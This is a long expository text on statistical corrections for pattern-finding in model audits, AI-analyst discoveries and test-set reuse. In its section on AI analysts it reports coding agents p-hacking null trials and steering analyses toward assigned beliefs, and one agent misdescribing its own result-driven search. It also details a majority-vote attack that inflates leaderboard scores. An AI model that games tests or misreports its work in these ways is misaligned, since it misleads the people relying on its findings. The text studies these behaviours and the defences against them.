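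The analyst can compare any slice, not only the worst, with the same shuffled maximums. If slices vary in size, the analyst should score them by p-value instead of by the gap in error rates. Otherwise slices of five photos, where large gaps often arise by chance, will dominate the shuffled results and hide a real weakness in a larger slice.

Shuffling also accounts for overlap between tags. If 50 tags were all near-synonyms for snow, Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 50. In each shuffle, though, the 50 slices would have similar error rates, so the worst slice would be only slightly worse than the others.

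The method works even when a search covers too many patterns to list. Boxer, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases*, look for bias among all subgroups that can be described by combining attributes such as age and sex. They compare the highest score with the highest scores from searches of permuted data. The null hypothesis determines what to shuffle. They test whether a model treats members of a protected class differently from otherwise similar people, so they shuffle membership of that class and leave the errors unchanged.

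Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tried several corrections in audits of Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. In one audit, the model had to find a code in a document full of tables, and the researchers made some questions harder by requiring long chains of lookups. The model got 65% of these questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the others. The researchers tested ten properties of the questions on half of the 160 examples. Three properties passed a permutation test of the kind described above at the 5% level. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, two passed at the 5% level and six at 10%. All of these also passed a check on the other half, which required a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction.

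They then tested two public benchmarks, with 7 and 41 properties, and no property remained significant after either correction. SliceLine, a search program, still found a group of questions in one benchmark with a 93% error rate. A developer who saw only that output could have reported it as a major weakness. The weakness might be real, since the group combined three properties and the tests covered only single ones.

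To measure false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors 50,000 times in each audit. Benjamini–Hochberg, set at 10%, flagged at least one property in 5% to 7% of the shuffles, even though many of the properties overlapped. The researchers' own method, JANUS, which compares the real properties with a limited number of shuffled "decoys", did worse. With 41 properties and 100 decoys, it flagged at least one property in 23% of the shuffles. Using 1,000 decoys reduced this to about 10%.

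A permutation test requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every rearrangement is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Photos from one foggy afternoon break this condition because their errors are correlated. Shuffling the photos individually spreads those errors out, which makes the real cluster look more surprising than it is. If all the photos from one camera have the same tag, the analyst can shuffle the tags between whole cameras instead. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) adds that it also matters how the shuffles are sampled, so an analyst can't simply use a few convenient rearrangements.

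The null hypothesis is also very broad, because it assumes that errors are unrelated to every property in the search. Suppose the model is worse at night and most snow photos were taken at night. Snow may test as significant even though it makes no difference. Shuffling errors separately within night photos and day photos would test the effect of snow separately from that of night. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), which deals with patient subgroups in medical trials, similarly warns that the attribute used to describe a subgroup may only be correlated with the one that matters.

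That paper describes its resampling method as cleanest when the search covers a complete, fixed list of subgroups. If a program generates the list from the errors, it has to generate a new list in every repetition. If a person wrote the list after reading the errors, that step is hard to repeat 1,000 times.

### The line-up

However, a person can repeat the inspection about 20 times. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) describes a test based on the police line-up, in which a witness has to pick out the suspect from a row of innocent people. Suppose the analyst has a map of the test photos, with similar photos close together and the model's errors in red, and thinks the red dots form a cluster.

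1. Make 19 more copies of the map, each with the red marks shuffled among the dots. These are the *null plots*.
2. Put the real map at a random position among them.
3. Ask someone who has never seen the real map which of the 20 looks most different, and why.
4. If they choose the real one, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

If the errors had no pattern, the real map would be like the shuffled ones, and the viewer would have one chance in 20 of picking it. That chance is the same whatever the viewer looks for, so nobody has to specify the pattern beforehand or count the possible patterns. The viewer's reason for the choice then suggests what the pattern is.

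The same could be done with the photos themselves. A colleague would receive 20 sheets of 20 photos, one with randomly chosen errors and the others with random photos from the whole test set, and would try to pick out the sheet of errors. This also guards against looking only at errors, because night photos, for example, would be common on every sheet if they were common in the test set.

With several viewers, the p-value is the chance that at least as many would pick the real plot by luck as actually did. If two of five pick it, that chance is 2.3%. The calculation assumes that the viewers choose independently. This is doubtful if they all see the same line-up, because one odd null plot may attract everybody. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (2014) adjusts for this dependence. Graphics Group @ ISU (2020), a research group at Iowa State University, describes a calculation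 that allows for some null plots being more eye-catching than others.

Buja and colleagues also propose a training exercise called the *Rorschach*, after the inkblot test. The analyst looks at a series of null plots and reports any patterns they see, all of which are spurious. The exercise shows analysts how often they see patterns in noise, but it doesn't test a particular finding. In *Graphical inference for infovis*, Wickham, Cook and colleagues recommend both exercises as protection against *apophenia*, the tendency to see patterns where there are none.

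An analyst can serve as the viewer only once, and only if they haven't already seen the real plot, because they would recognise it. This excludes most people who already suspect a pattern. One viewer with 20 plots can't produce a p-value below 0.05, and few people will look carefully at 100. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) replaces the viewer with an image model, which isn't limited by fatigue, and suggests using at least 100 null plots.

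Null plots can also be hard to make. *EVM* (2023), which presents a tool for checking statistical models while exploring data, calls this "a non-trivial challenge" and calls the need for impartial observers "impractical". If the null plots lack some obvious but uninteresting feature of the real data, the viewer will spot the real plot immediately, which proves very little. Shuffling errors avoids some of this problem because every plot contains the same photos.

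*A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) cites earlier research suggesting that line-ups can detect a simple relationship about as reliably as a standard test. The same research found line-ups generally unnecessary where a standard test exists. The two-proportion test is much less work for checking a written claim about snow. A line-up is more useful for checking a vague impression that the errors "look clustered".

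### Whether exploratory findings need correcting

Some statisticians think that correcting for the number of patterns examined defeats the purpose of exploration, which is to find things nobody expected. Buja and colleagues warn that strict testing alone leads to "missed discovery", where the analyst never notices a structure in the data. Wickham and colleagues, quoted in the lecture slides *Vision and Perception*, accept a few wrong decisions at an early stage but want more caution when approving a possibly dangerous drug.

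The opposing worry is that people forget which findings were exploratory. Pu and Kay, in *The Garden of Forking Paths in Visualization*, note that even John Tukey, the statistician who championed exploratory analysis, called it "destructively foolish" to treat its findings as confirmed. They add that most charting tools do nothing to separate exploratory findings from confirmed ones. A suspicion about snow can go from a notebook to a slide to a report without anyone testing it.

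The dispute is partly about what the analyst wants to know. Gelman noted in *In one of life's horrible ironies* (2014) that he had written a paper on why researchers usually needn't worry about multiple comparisons, but now spent lots of time worrying about them. The earlier paper was about estimating many groups at once with a model that pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly for smaller groups. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*.

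The snow group has 8 errors in 20, or 40%, compared with an average of 20%. If the true error rates of the 50 groups have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate for snow is about 25%. If the true rates don't vary, it is 20%. The analyst estimates the variation from all 50 groups together. This method gives a sensible ranking of groups to investigate without a pass mark. But it requires a record of all the groups, and a group with the same test result and a true error rate of 40% would also be estimated at about 25%.

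When safety is at stake, a missed weakness can do far more harm than a false alarm. With 200 photos per group, applying Bonferroni for ten claims would cut the chance of detecting the 12-point gap on snow from 80% to 50%. For a car's camera, it makes little sense to miss half of such weaknesses to avoid collecting a few hundred unnecessary photos.

In safety work, false alarms are also harmful, since engineers who chase imaginary weaknesses have less time for real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg make a similar point about drug screening, where too many false leads would overburden the next stage. A reasonable policy is to use a lenient limit to decide what to investigate and a corrected one to decide what to report as established. In the example of ten p-values, the team would collect more photos for all six patterns below 0.05, and perhaps for a seventh if a failure there could kill someone.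 It would report only two or four as confirmed, depending on the correction used.

An audit that confirms nothing after correction is weak evidence of safety. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits the same size as their own, each with one real gap of 10 points. Their method confirmed the gap less than 4% of the time. To have an 80% chance of being confirmed, the gap had to be about 36 to 47 points, depending on the audit.

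If the aim is to show that a model is safe, the developer can presume that the error rate on each critical slice is over a fixed limit until a test shows that it is *below* it. Suppose the developer accepts the model only if all ten slices pass at the 5% level. No correction is necessary, because if any slice is over the limit, that slice has at most a 5% chance of passing. However, small slices will often fail for lack of data even when the model is good on them.

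### Correcting on all the data or testing on half

An analyst with a fixed amount of data can search all of it and correct for the number of patterns examined, or search half and test the best candidates on the other half. Splitting is more convenient, but it usually has less statistical power.

Suppose each slice has 200 photos, the normal error rate is 20%, and one slice has a true error rate of 35%. The first method tests every slice on all 200 of its photos, with a Bonferroni correction. The second uses half of each slice's photos to pick the ten slices with the highest error rates, then tests those ten on their remaining 100 photos, correcting for ten tests.

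| Slices searched | Chance of detecting the weak slice, all data | Chance of detecting it, split in half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 94% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 61% |

Correcting for 1,000 slices reduces the chance of detecting a weak slice less than splitting the photos in half does. After a split, the slice has to show poor results in both halves, each a small sample. It is therefore better to use all the data when a computer searches a fixed list of slices, with a permutation test if the slices overlap a lot.

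The table assumes that the analyst can list every slice the search covered. An analyst who has been looking through photos can't do this, so they can't use the first method. If they split the data in half, they can search the first half however they like, including by hunch, and have to correct only for the claims they test on the second half. The second half also gives an unbiased estimate of each gap, provided that the analyst reports every claim tested on it.

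Some methods combine a check on separate data with a correction for multiple comparisons. *SubROC* (2025) presents a program that searches one part of the data for subgroups on which a classifier performs unusually. It then compares each subgroup in the other part with 1,000 random subsets of the same size and class balance, and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. Repantis and colleagues found that adding their check on the second half of the data to Benjamini–Hochberg reduced the share of shuffled audits with false alarms from 5–7% to about 1.5%.

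Some data, such as the time series and networks that Savvides and colleagues mention, can't be split into two independent parts. The analyst then has to choose the tests before looking at the data, or wait for new data.

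## Checking patterns proposed by AI analysts

Language models now do much of the work that the previous sections left to a person, such as reading another model's outputs, suggesting patterns and deciding what to try next. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) gives the example of an automated research system that tests 2,000 hypotheses overnight. If all 2,000 were false, about 100 would still pass tests at the 5% level.

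An AI analyst that can query the model it is studying can get new examples by sending new prompts, unlike someone with a fixed collection of photos. Its queries are limited, so it has to divide them between looking for patterns and testing them.

### Failure cases and failure modes

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish failure cases from failure modes. An image model has a *failure case* if it gets the mirror image of one snowflake wrong, and a *failure mode* if it gets more than 10% of snowflakes wrong. Reporting a failure mode is therefore a pattern claim. Automated red-teaming, in which one AI system searches for prompts that make another misbehave, mostly finds failure cases, which don't establish how often a model fails or on what kind of prompt.

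The researchers, at Google DeepMind, gave AI agents two text tasks and three image tasks.

| Task | What the agent looks for |
|---|---|
| Word Count | Dishes for which the model's recipe is shorter in English than in French more than 10% of the time |
| Hedging | Contested topics on which more than 33% of answers contain no hedging words |
| Cats | Prompts that produce orange cats unusually often |
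| Handedness | Activities for which the model draws right-handed people unusually often |
| Symmetry | Patterns whose missing half the model completes correctly more, or less, than 90% of the time |

Nobody has a list of the true patterns in such models, so the researchers checked each claim by trying to reproduce it. They gave the wording of the claim to a fresh agent, told it to try to disprove the claim as well as prove it, and had it send the model 100 new queries. They counted the claim as a true discovery if the p-value was 0.05 or less.

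This standard misses small effects. If the claim is that accuracy is below 90% and the true accuracy is 85%, testing 100 queries will confirm the claim only about 43% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on the Storey estimator to estimate the false discovery rate. When a claim is false, its p-value on new data should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. About half of false claims should therefore have a p-value above 0.5, while true claims rarely do, so doubling the number of claims above 0.5 gives an estimate of how many are false. This estimate is too high when claims are the reverse of the truth, because nearly all of their p-values are then above 0.5. On average, though, the two measures mostly agreed.

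### How often unchecked AI analysts were wrong

Madras and colleagues tried five existing ways of using an AI agent to find patterns. None of them included a statistical test.

| How the agent worked | False discovery rate, text | False discovery rate, images |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report: asked the model to describe its own behaviour | 93% | 67% |
| Uniform probing: spread its queries evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% |
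| Repeated-sample probing: used fewer categories and repeated each query | 63% | 59% |
| Adaptive red teaming: wrote difficult queries, using earlier answers as a guide | 45% | 51% |
| Investigator agent: kept a log of all answers and planned each batch from it | 27% | 53% |

The average rate across all tasks ranged from about 40% for the investigator agent to about 80% for self-report. Rates on individual tasks ranged from 8% to 100%.

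Some of the false claims were badly wrong. One, based on the image model gpt-image-2's answers about itself, was that its accuracy fell below 90% on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but it got 99 out of 100 right in the check. The investigator agent, which did look at outputs, claimed a similar weakness on half-hidden Chinese characters, but the model got 95 out of 100 of those right. A claim about columns of stacked symbols held up, because the model completed only 70 out of 100.

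No method was dependable. On Word Count, adaptive red teaming had a false discovery rate of 8% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran it and 83% when Gemini 3.5 Flash did. With the investigator agent, the rate was 45% for Claude and 19% for Gemini. A developer couldn't have told from the model or method which lists of claims to trust. Many of the agents ran on small or older models, so the strongest current models may do better.

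### Evidence that can be multiplied

An agent that tests a pattern in several rounds has to combine the results, but multiplying the p-values doesn't work. Two tests that each give p = 0.2 are unremarkable, yet their p-values multiply to 0.04. If the null hypothesis is true, two p-values will have a product that small about 17% of the time.

An *e-value* is a measure of evidence that can be multiplied. It is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money a gambler holds after betting $1 against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect a profit, even after staking the whole sum again on the next round. Staking the whole sum multiplies the results of the two rounds, so the product of the two e-values is also an e-value.

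Large e-values are unlikely to arise by chance. If an e-value averages at most 1, it can reach 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because a value of 20 occurring 5% of the time already contributes 1 to the average. The 5% limit still holds if the analyst checks the running product after every round and stops as soon as it reaches 20. With p-values, stopping early in this way raises the rate of false alarms.

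Madras and colleagues convert each round's p-value with the formula

E = k p^(k − 1)

where k is a constant between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses in advance. With k = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p.

| p-value | E, with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 |

Two rounds with p = 0.01 each have an e-value of 5, so their product is 25. If a third round gives p = 0.64, its e-value is 0.625 and the product drops to about 16. A smaller k makes the bet riskier. With k = 0.2, p = 0.01 has an e-value of 8 instead of 5, but the gambler loses 65% of the money instead of 29% when p = 0.5.

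Converting p-values to e-values makes a single test much stricter. An e-value threshold of 20 and a p-value threshold of 0.05 both limit false alarms to 5%, but with k = 0.5, reaching an e-value of 20 requires a p-value of about 0.0006. In return, the analyst can add rounds and stop whenever they like.

### The e-BH rule

To decide which of many patterns to accept, the researchers use *e-BH*, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. For K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α:

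1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Give the largest a limit of K/α, the second K/(2α), the third K/(3α), and so on.
3. Find the last e-value in the list that reaches its limit, and accept it along with all the larger ones.

With ten hypotheses and a target of 0.1, K/α is 100. A single pattern needs an e-value of at least 100 to pass, two patterns need at least 50 each, and four need at least 25 each. Four patterns that each had two rounds with p = 0.01 would therefore all pass, although one such pattern on its own would not.

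To prove that this works, suppose the rule accepts R patterns. Each accepted pattern has an e-value E of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/K. Each false pattern among them adds 1/R, and therefore at most αE/K, to the false share of the list. There are at most K false patterns, and their e-values average at most 1, so the expected false share is at most α.

The argument never assumes that the tests are independent. This suits AI analysts, which tend to propose overlapping patterns.

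A stricter rule is appropriate when even one false acceptance would cause serious problems. Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, use e-values to decide whether to replace a language model's confidence scores with adjusted ones. With H candidate replacements, they approve one only if its e-value on held-out labels is at least H/α. With ten candidates and α = 0.1, each would need an e-value of at least 100, however well the others did. This limits to α the chance of approving even one candidate that is no improvement. They warn that the guarantee no longer holds if someone chooses the procedure after seeing the results.

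### Half the queries to explore, half to test

The easiest way to add a check is to wrap it around an existing agent. Madras and colleagues let the agent explore with half of its queries and list the patterns it proposes. They then split the other half equally among those patterns, test each pattern on its new queries, convert the p-values to e-values and apply e-BH. On Word Count, with 900 queries and ten listed patterns, each pattern would get 45 new queries.

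The wrapper reduced the false discovery rate on the text tasks to 2% or less for all five methods, but true discoveries fell by 36% on average across all tasks. For many purposes that is a good trade-off. On the text tasks, the investigator agent alone listed 7.5 patterns per run, of which 4.0 passed the check on 100 new queries. With the wrapper it listed 3.2, of which 3.0 passed, so it lost one true pattern and more than three unconfirmed ones.

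The results on images were less consistent. The researchers had set a target of 10%, but the averages ranged from 7% to 19%, and self-report on Handedness still had a rate of 29%. They suspect that some claims were worded too loosely to test properly. If two agents read a claim differently, they may test different things.

An analyst who tests each pattern only once, on its own new queries, may not need e-values, because the p-values are then independent. Benjamini–Hochberg would accept a lone pattern among ten at p = 0.01, while basic e-BH with k = 0.5 would require p = 0.000025. The researchers used a less strict "boosted" version of e-BH. E-values are most useful when the analyst decides, round by round, which patterns deserve more queries.

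### DISCO

Madras and colleagues designed their own method, DISCO, for that situation. It addresses a limitation of e-BH, which requires the number of hypotheses in advance. On Word Count, 900 queries in rounds of 30 allow for up to 30 hypotheses. If the analyst plans for 30 and the agent tests only ten, a lone pattern needs an e-value of 300 instead of 100.

Setting K to the actual number of patterns afterwards would be unsafe. Suppose a false pattern reaches an e-value of 80 early by luck. An agent that can see this might stop proposing new patterns and keep testing old ones. The list would then stay short, and the limit low, exactly when a false pattern looked good. The proof of e-BH doesn't cover this case because it treats K as fixed.

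DISCO prevents this by restricting what the agent knows when it chooses the next step:

1. A selector either picks a pattern that is still open or proposes a new one. It sees the wording of earlier patterns and whether the evidence for each is weak, moderate or strong. It doesn't see the model's outputs or exact e-values.
2. The first time a pattern comes up, another agent fixes the test, its direction and the baseline rate. Later rounds have to use the same plan.
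3. A separate call to a language model, without access to any results, writes the queries.
4. The target model responds, a script or a judging model scores the responses, and the agent multiplies the new e-value into the pattern's total.
5. DISCO freezes a pattern when its total reaches 50 or after three rounds, and the agent can't test it again. It also drops a pattern whose total falls below 0.99.
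6. When the queries run out, DISCO applies e-BH using the number of patterns actually tested, at a level adjusted for the remaining risk.

That risk is mainly that a false pattern reaches the freezing threshold by luck. In the version of the guarantee that holds before a run starts, the false discovery rate is at most

α × A + K × H

where K is the largest possible number of patterns, H is the chance that a false pattern reaches the threshold, and A is the average e-value of a false pattern that doesn't, taking the worst case over the number of rounds. For α = 0.05, K = 30, k = 0.5 and a threshold of 200, H is 0.00006 and A is about 1, so the limit is 5.2%. With k = 0.2 and a threshold of 50, H is 0.0026 and A is 0.75, and the limit rises to about 12%.

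For the five tasks, the researchers used a version calculated after each run, with a target of 10%. This version holds as long as no false pattern has reached the threshold. The average chance that none had reached it was at least 96% on the text tasks and 98% on the image tasks.

| Method | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images | False discovery rate, text and images |
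|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, unchecked | 4.0 | 3.5 | 27%, 53% |
| Investigator agent with the wrapper | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2%, 10% |
| Round-by-round testing, e-BH with the maximum number of patterns | 4.4 | 4.1 | 1%, 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 | 0%, 1% |
| Round-by-round testing, accepting any e-value of 10 or more | 7.9 | 5.9 | 1%, 1% |

DISCO found more true patterns than even the unchecked investigator. Withholding results from the selector did not visibly reduce the number of true discoveries. DISCO made 8.9 true discoveries on text and 7.0 on images when the selector received only the three coarse grades. A variant that gave the selector all the results, but had a weaker guarantee, made 5.3 on text and 6.8 on images.

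However, the results behind these averages vary widely. On Handedness, DISCO made 13.2 true discoveries per run, but on Symmetry it made about one, fewer than the unchecked investigator's 2.3. Every accepted statement also counts as a discovery, so several versions of one underlying habit could each be counted.

The last row of the table shows that accepting every pattern with an e-value of at least 10 did about as well as DISCO, even though this rule limits the chance of error only for each pattern separately and doesn't limit the false discovery rate. The rule failed in a simulation where real patterns were rare, as they were in the charts that misled Zgraggen and colleagues' students. Limiting the false discovery rate is therefore more important when auditing a model with few weaknesses than when auditing a poor one.

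### Errors that new queries repeat

A claim that passes these checks holds for the kind of prompt the agents tested it on. One of DISCO's confirmed findings is that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. A language model wrote the prompts for both discovery and the check. People may describe gentle cats differently, and Madras and colleagues leave open whether such patterns carry over to prompts generated in other ways.

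Checking a pattern on new data can also miss the judge's errors. A language model decided which cats were orange, and the check used the same kind of judge. If the judge tended to call cream-coloured cats orange, and gentle cats were more often cream, the false pattern that orange cats are gentler would reappear in every new batch. Word Count avoids this problem because a script counts the words. For other tasks, someone needs to check the judge against human labels.

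*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a related danger of using a language model to label research data. Trying different models or prompts can turn a null result into a significant one, or hide a real effect. These choices change the data themselves, so correcting for the number of statistical tests doesn't account for them. DISCO fixes its test plan before the first query, but its guarantee doesn't cover rerunning it with several judges and keeping the most interesting list.

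The baseline also needs checking. An agent that tests whether more than 20% of gentle cats are orange will report a pattern if the figure is 30%, but this is a finding about gentle cats only if other cats are less often orange. Locking the plan stops the agent from changing the baseline later, but the baseline may still be a poor choice.

The guarantee also requires that each answer depend only on the current prompt, so it doesn't hold if the target model retains earlier queries. Every round must use new queries, and the wording of a pattern must stay fixed. If the agent narrows "snowflakes" to "snowflakes with many branches" after seeing some failures, the narrower pattern is a new hypothesis whose evidence restarts at 1. Madras and colleagues list reusing data and modifying hypotheses as open problems.

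Instructions alone may not keep the training and validation data separate. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* points out that code written by a language model might accidentally train on the validation data. The resulting p-values would be far too low, and no correction could fix them. The paper proposes building the separation into the software that runs the agent.

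### AI analysts with a fixed dataset

An AI analyst can use new queries to check a pattern only when it is studying a model that somebody can run. When it is studying a survey or a finished set of test results, it has to work with the data it has. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) therefore sets some data aside and accepts an AI-written hypothesis if it helps to predict outcomes in that data at the 5% significance level, after a Bonferroni correction. The paper also reports a "false discovery rate", which it defines as the share of accepted hypotheses that experts reject. This differs from the standard false discovery rate because experts can reject a true hypothesis that is surprising or accept a false one that is plausible. *When AI Does Science* (2025) takes three radiation biology hypotheses from an AI system called KOSMOS, treats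 them as preliminary, and compares them with simulations in which the null hypothesis is true.

Without such a check, the results can be very poor. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) invented trials of a job-support programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measures (nine outcomes, each measured twice). They asked AI coding agents for a "compelling, defensible finding".

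| Agent | Runs that reported a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result about 60% of the time. The GPT agents must therefore also have searched among subgroups or analysis methods. Their statistics were otherwise sound. When the researchers ran GPT-6-Luna's finished programs on newly generated trials, only 4% to 6% of the results were significant, as expected at a 5% significance level.

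Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and had each try 100 analyses of the same data before choosing one to report. The two sides reported opposing conclusions, even after the researchers had shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship. A reviewer would struggle to notice the problem. In the full study, which covered four questions, 86% of the 160 reports passed a methodological review by AI. Panels of human experts checked a sample of 40 reports, and in 78% of these, most of the panel found no major error. The gap between the two sides was close to zero in the first round of ten analyses and grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next.

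When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration study with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, the assigned beliefs no longer had this effect. But GPT-6-Luna also found an effect in 98% of the empty trials, so resistance to one kind of pressure evidently doesn't protect a model from another.

The agents' accounts of their own work aren't reliable either. In another analysis of the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna described its search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". In reruns, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose its reported analysis when the data made that analysis look at least as significant. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't solve the problem because they chose which comparisons to count after seeing the data.

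Preregistration is also less reliable with AI analysts. A time stamp shows when someone wrote down a plan, but they could have used a language model to run the whole analysis many times beforehand. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering a plan for a model that hasn't been released yet.

If no new data are available, researchers can use the fact that an AI analyst, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it saw. Gunsilius and colleagues propose the following correction:

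1. Save the program that produced the reported result.
2. Draw many random subsets of the data and run the program on each. Separate the subsets where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
3. Restart the agent on subsets of both kinds, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Divide its chance of choosing that analysis on the favourable subsets by its overall chance, allowing for how rare favourable data would be under the null hypothesis. Multiply the reported p-value by the result.

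In the immigration example, the agent chose the same analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 others. The multiplier was 2.42, which raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030. In the trials with no effect, the typical multiplier was 19, and the share of false positives fell from 98% to about 5%.

The correction requires many reruns, 640 per result for that last figure, and it loses power. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected an effect 50% of the time. Running the agent's chosen analysis on a new trial of the same size would have detected one 68% of the time, and a test of employment planned in advance would have done so 79% of the time. The method also assumes that nobody changed the instructions after seeing results. If a person reads the agent's first answer and asks it to look again at women over 40, rerunning the agent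 doesn't reproduce the person's part of the search.

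## Reusing one test set to choose between models

People also score many models on the same test set and keep the model with the highest score. Suppose a team trains 100 models that are all 80% accurate on the population and make their errors independently. On a test set of 1,000 examples, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the best of the 100 scores will be about 83% on average. If the team reports this score, it overstates its model's accuracy by about three points, even though it calculated every score correctly.

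| Models compared, all truly 80% accurate | Average best score, 1,000 examples | Average best score, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 81.9% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.0% | 81.3% |

Choosing between models by their scores on one test set is the mildest form of *test-set overfitting*, in which a result is better on the reused test set than on the population because someone fitted their choices to that set. It makes the usual confidence interval unreliable. If 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 1,000 examples, the 95% interval around the best score contains 80% only about 5% of the time.

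Real models tend to fail on many of the same examples, which reduces the inflation. If the errors of every pair of models had a correlation of 0.75, the best of the 100 would score about 81.6% instead of 83.1%.

Picking the top scorer can still be a good way to choose a model. Suppose the errors are independent again, but the models' true accuracies vary around 80% with a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer would average about 84% on the test set and 81.6% on new examples. The team would have chosen a better model than most, but would overestimate its accuracy.

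### A bound for models fixed in advance

*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far a score is likely to be from the truth. For one model, fixed before anyone draws the n test examples, the chance that its score is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2ε²n). The *union bound* extends this to k models, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is therefore at most

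2k e^(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 1,000 examples, the limit on the error is 4.3 points for one model, 6.4 for 100 models and 8.0 for 10,000. These limits are wider than the inflation in the table because they hold for models of any accuracy, however their errors are related. The limit scales as √(log k / n) for k models and n examples, so a team that chooses its models in advance can compare a very large number of them on one test set.

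Blum and Hardt (2015) point out in *The Ladder* that this argument fails when scores influence later models. Different data would have led the developer to test different models, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths. The union bound then has to cover every model the developer could have tested, which may be far more than k.

Hardt and Recht count the possible models with a tree. The first model can get anywhere from 0 to n examples right, so it has n + 1 possible scores. The developer may respond to each score with a different second model, and to each of the second model's scores with a different third. After k rounds, the tree contains at most (n + 1)^k models. Because the tree includes the developer's response to every possible score, it doesn't depend on the actual test set, and the union bound applies. But log k in the formula becomes k log(n + 1), so the error can grow as √(k log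 n / n). With 1,000 examples and 100 models, the limit is 59 percentage points, which is too large to be useful.

### A high score from random guesses

The tree gives only an upper limit on the error in the scores, but a simple attack can produce errors almost that large. Suppose the test set consists of n yes-or-no questions with hidden answers.

1. Write k lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and note its score.
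3. Keep the lists that scored above 50%.
4. For each question, take the majority answer among the kept lists, and submit the result.

With 1,000 questions, a kept list scores about 51.3% on average, so it is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on each test question. A majority vote of many such lists is right even more often.

| Random lists submitted | Score of the best list | Score of the majority vote | Accuracy on new questions |
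|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The vote's advantage over guessing is of order √(k/n), while picking the best list gives an advantage of about √(log k / n). Both advantages exist only on the test set. Low-scoring lists are as useful to the attacker as high-scoring ones. If the attacker reversed the answers on the discarded lists and included them in the vote, the vote from 1,000 submissions would score about 79%.

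Blum and Hardt simulated this attack on Kaggle, a platform that hosts machine learning competitions. Kaggle uses some of its hidden labels for a public leaderboard during the competition and the rest for the final ranking. In the simulation, 4,000 of 12,000 labels determined the public score, and the attacker didn't need to know which ones. The vote got a strongly inflated public score but scored about 50% on the other 8,000 labels. Kaggle rounded its scores to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt proved that rounding doesn't stop the attack if the steps are no larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of public labels. That limit is 1.6 percentage points here.

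Developers can overfit to a test set even with a procedure that looks sensible. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. Each example had 10,000 attributes, all random and unrelated to its label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept those with a similar correlation in the test set. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, though no classifier could beat 50% on new data. Checking each attribute on the test set had selected those whose chance correlations happened to agree in both sets.

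### Why limited or noisy answers help

In Hardt and Recht's tree, every possible answer starts a new branch. If the evaluator reports only whether a model beat the previous best, each model has two branches instead of n + 1. If the answer is nearly always "no", only paths with a few "yes" answers remain possible. The developer could then have reached far fewer models, so the union bound becomes useful again.

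The evaluator can make it harder for the attacker to tell which submissions were lucky by adding random noise to each score. If the noise has a standard deviation of five points, the attacker will keep many unlucky lists, and the vote from 1,000 submissions will score about 57% instead of 71%. The same noise would rarely hide the difference between a 60% model and an 80% model. But an attacker can average out the noise by submitting almost the same list many times, so the evaluator also has to limit how many scores it reports.

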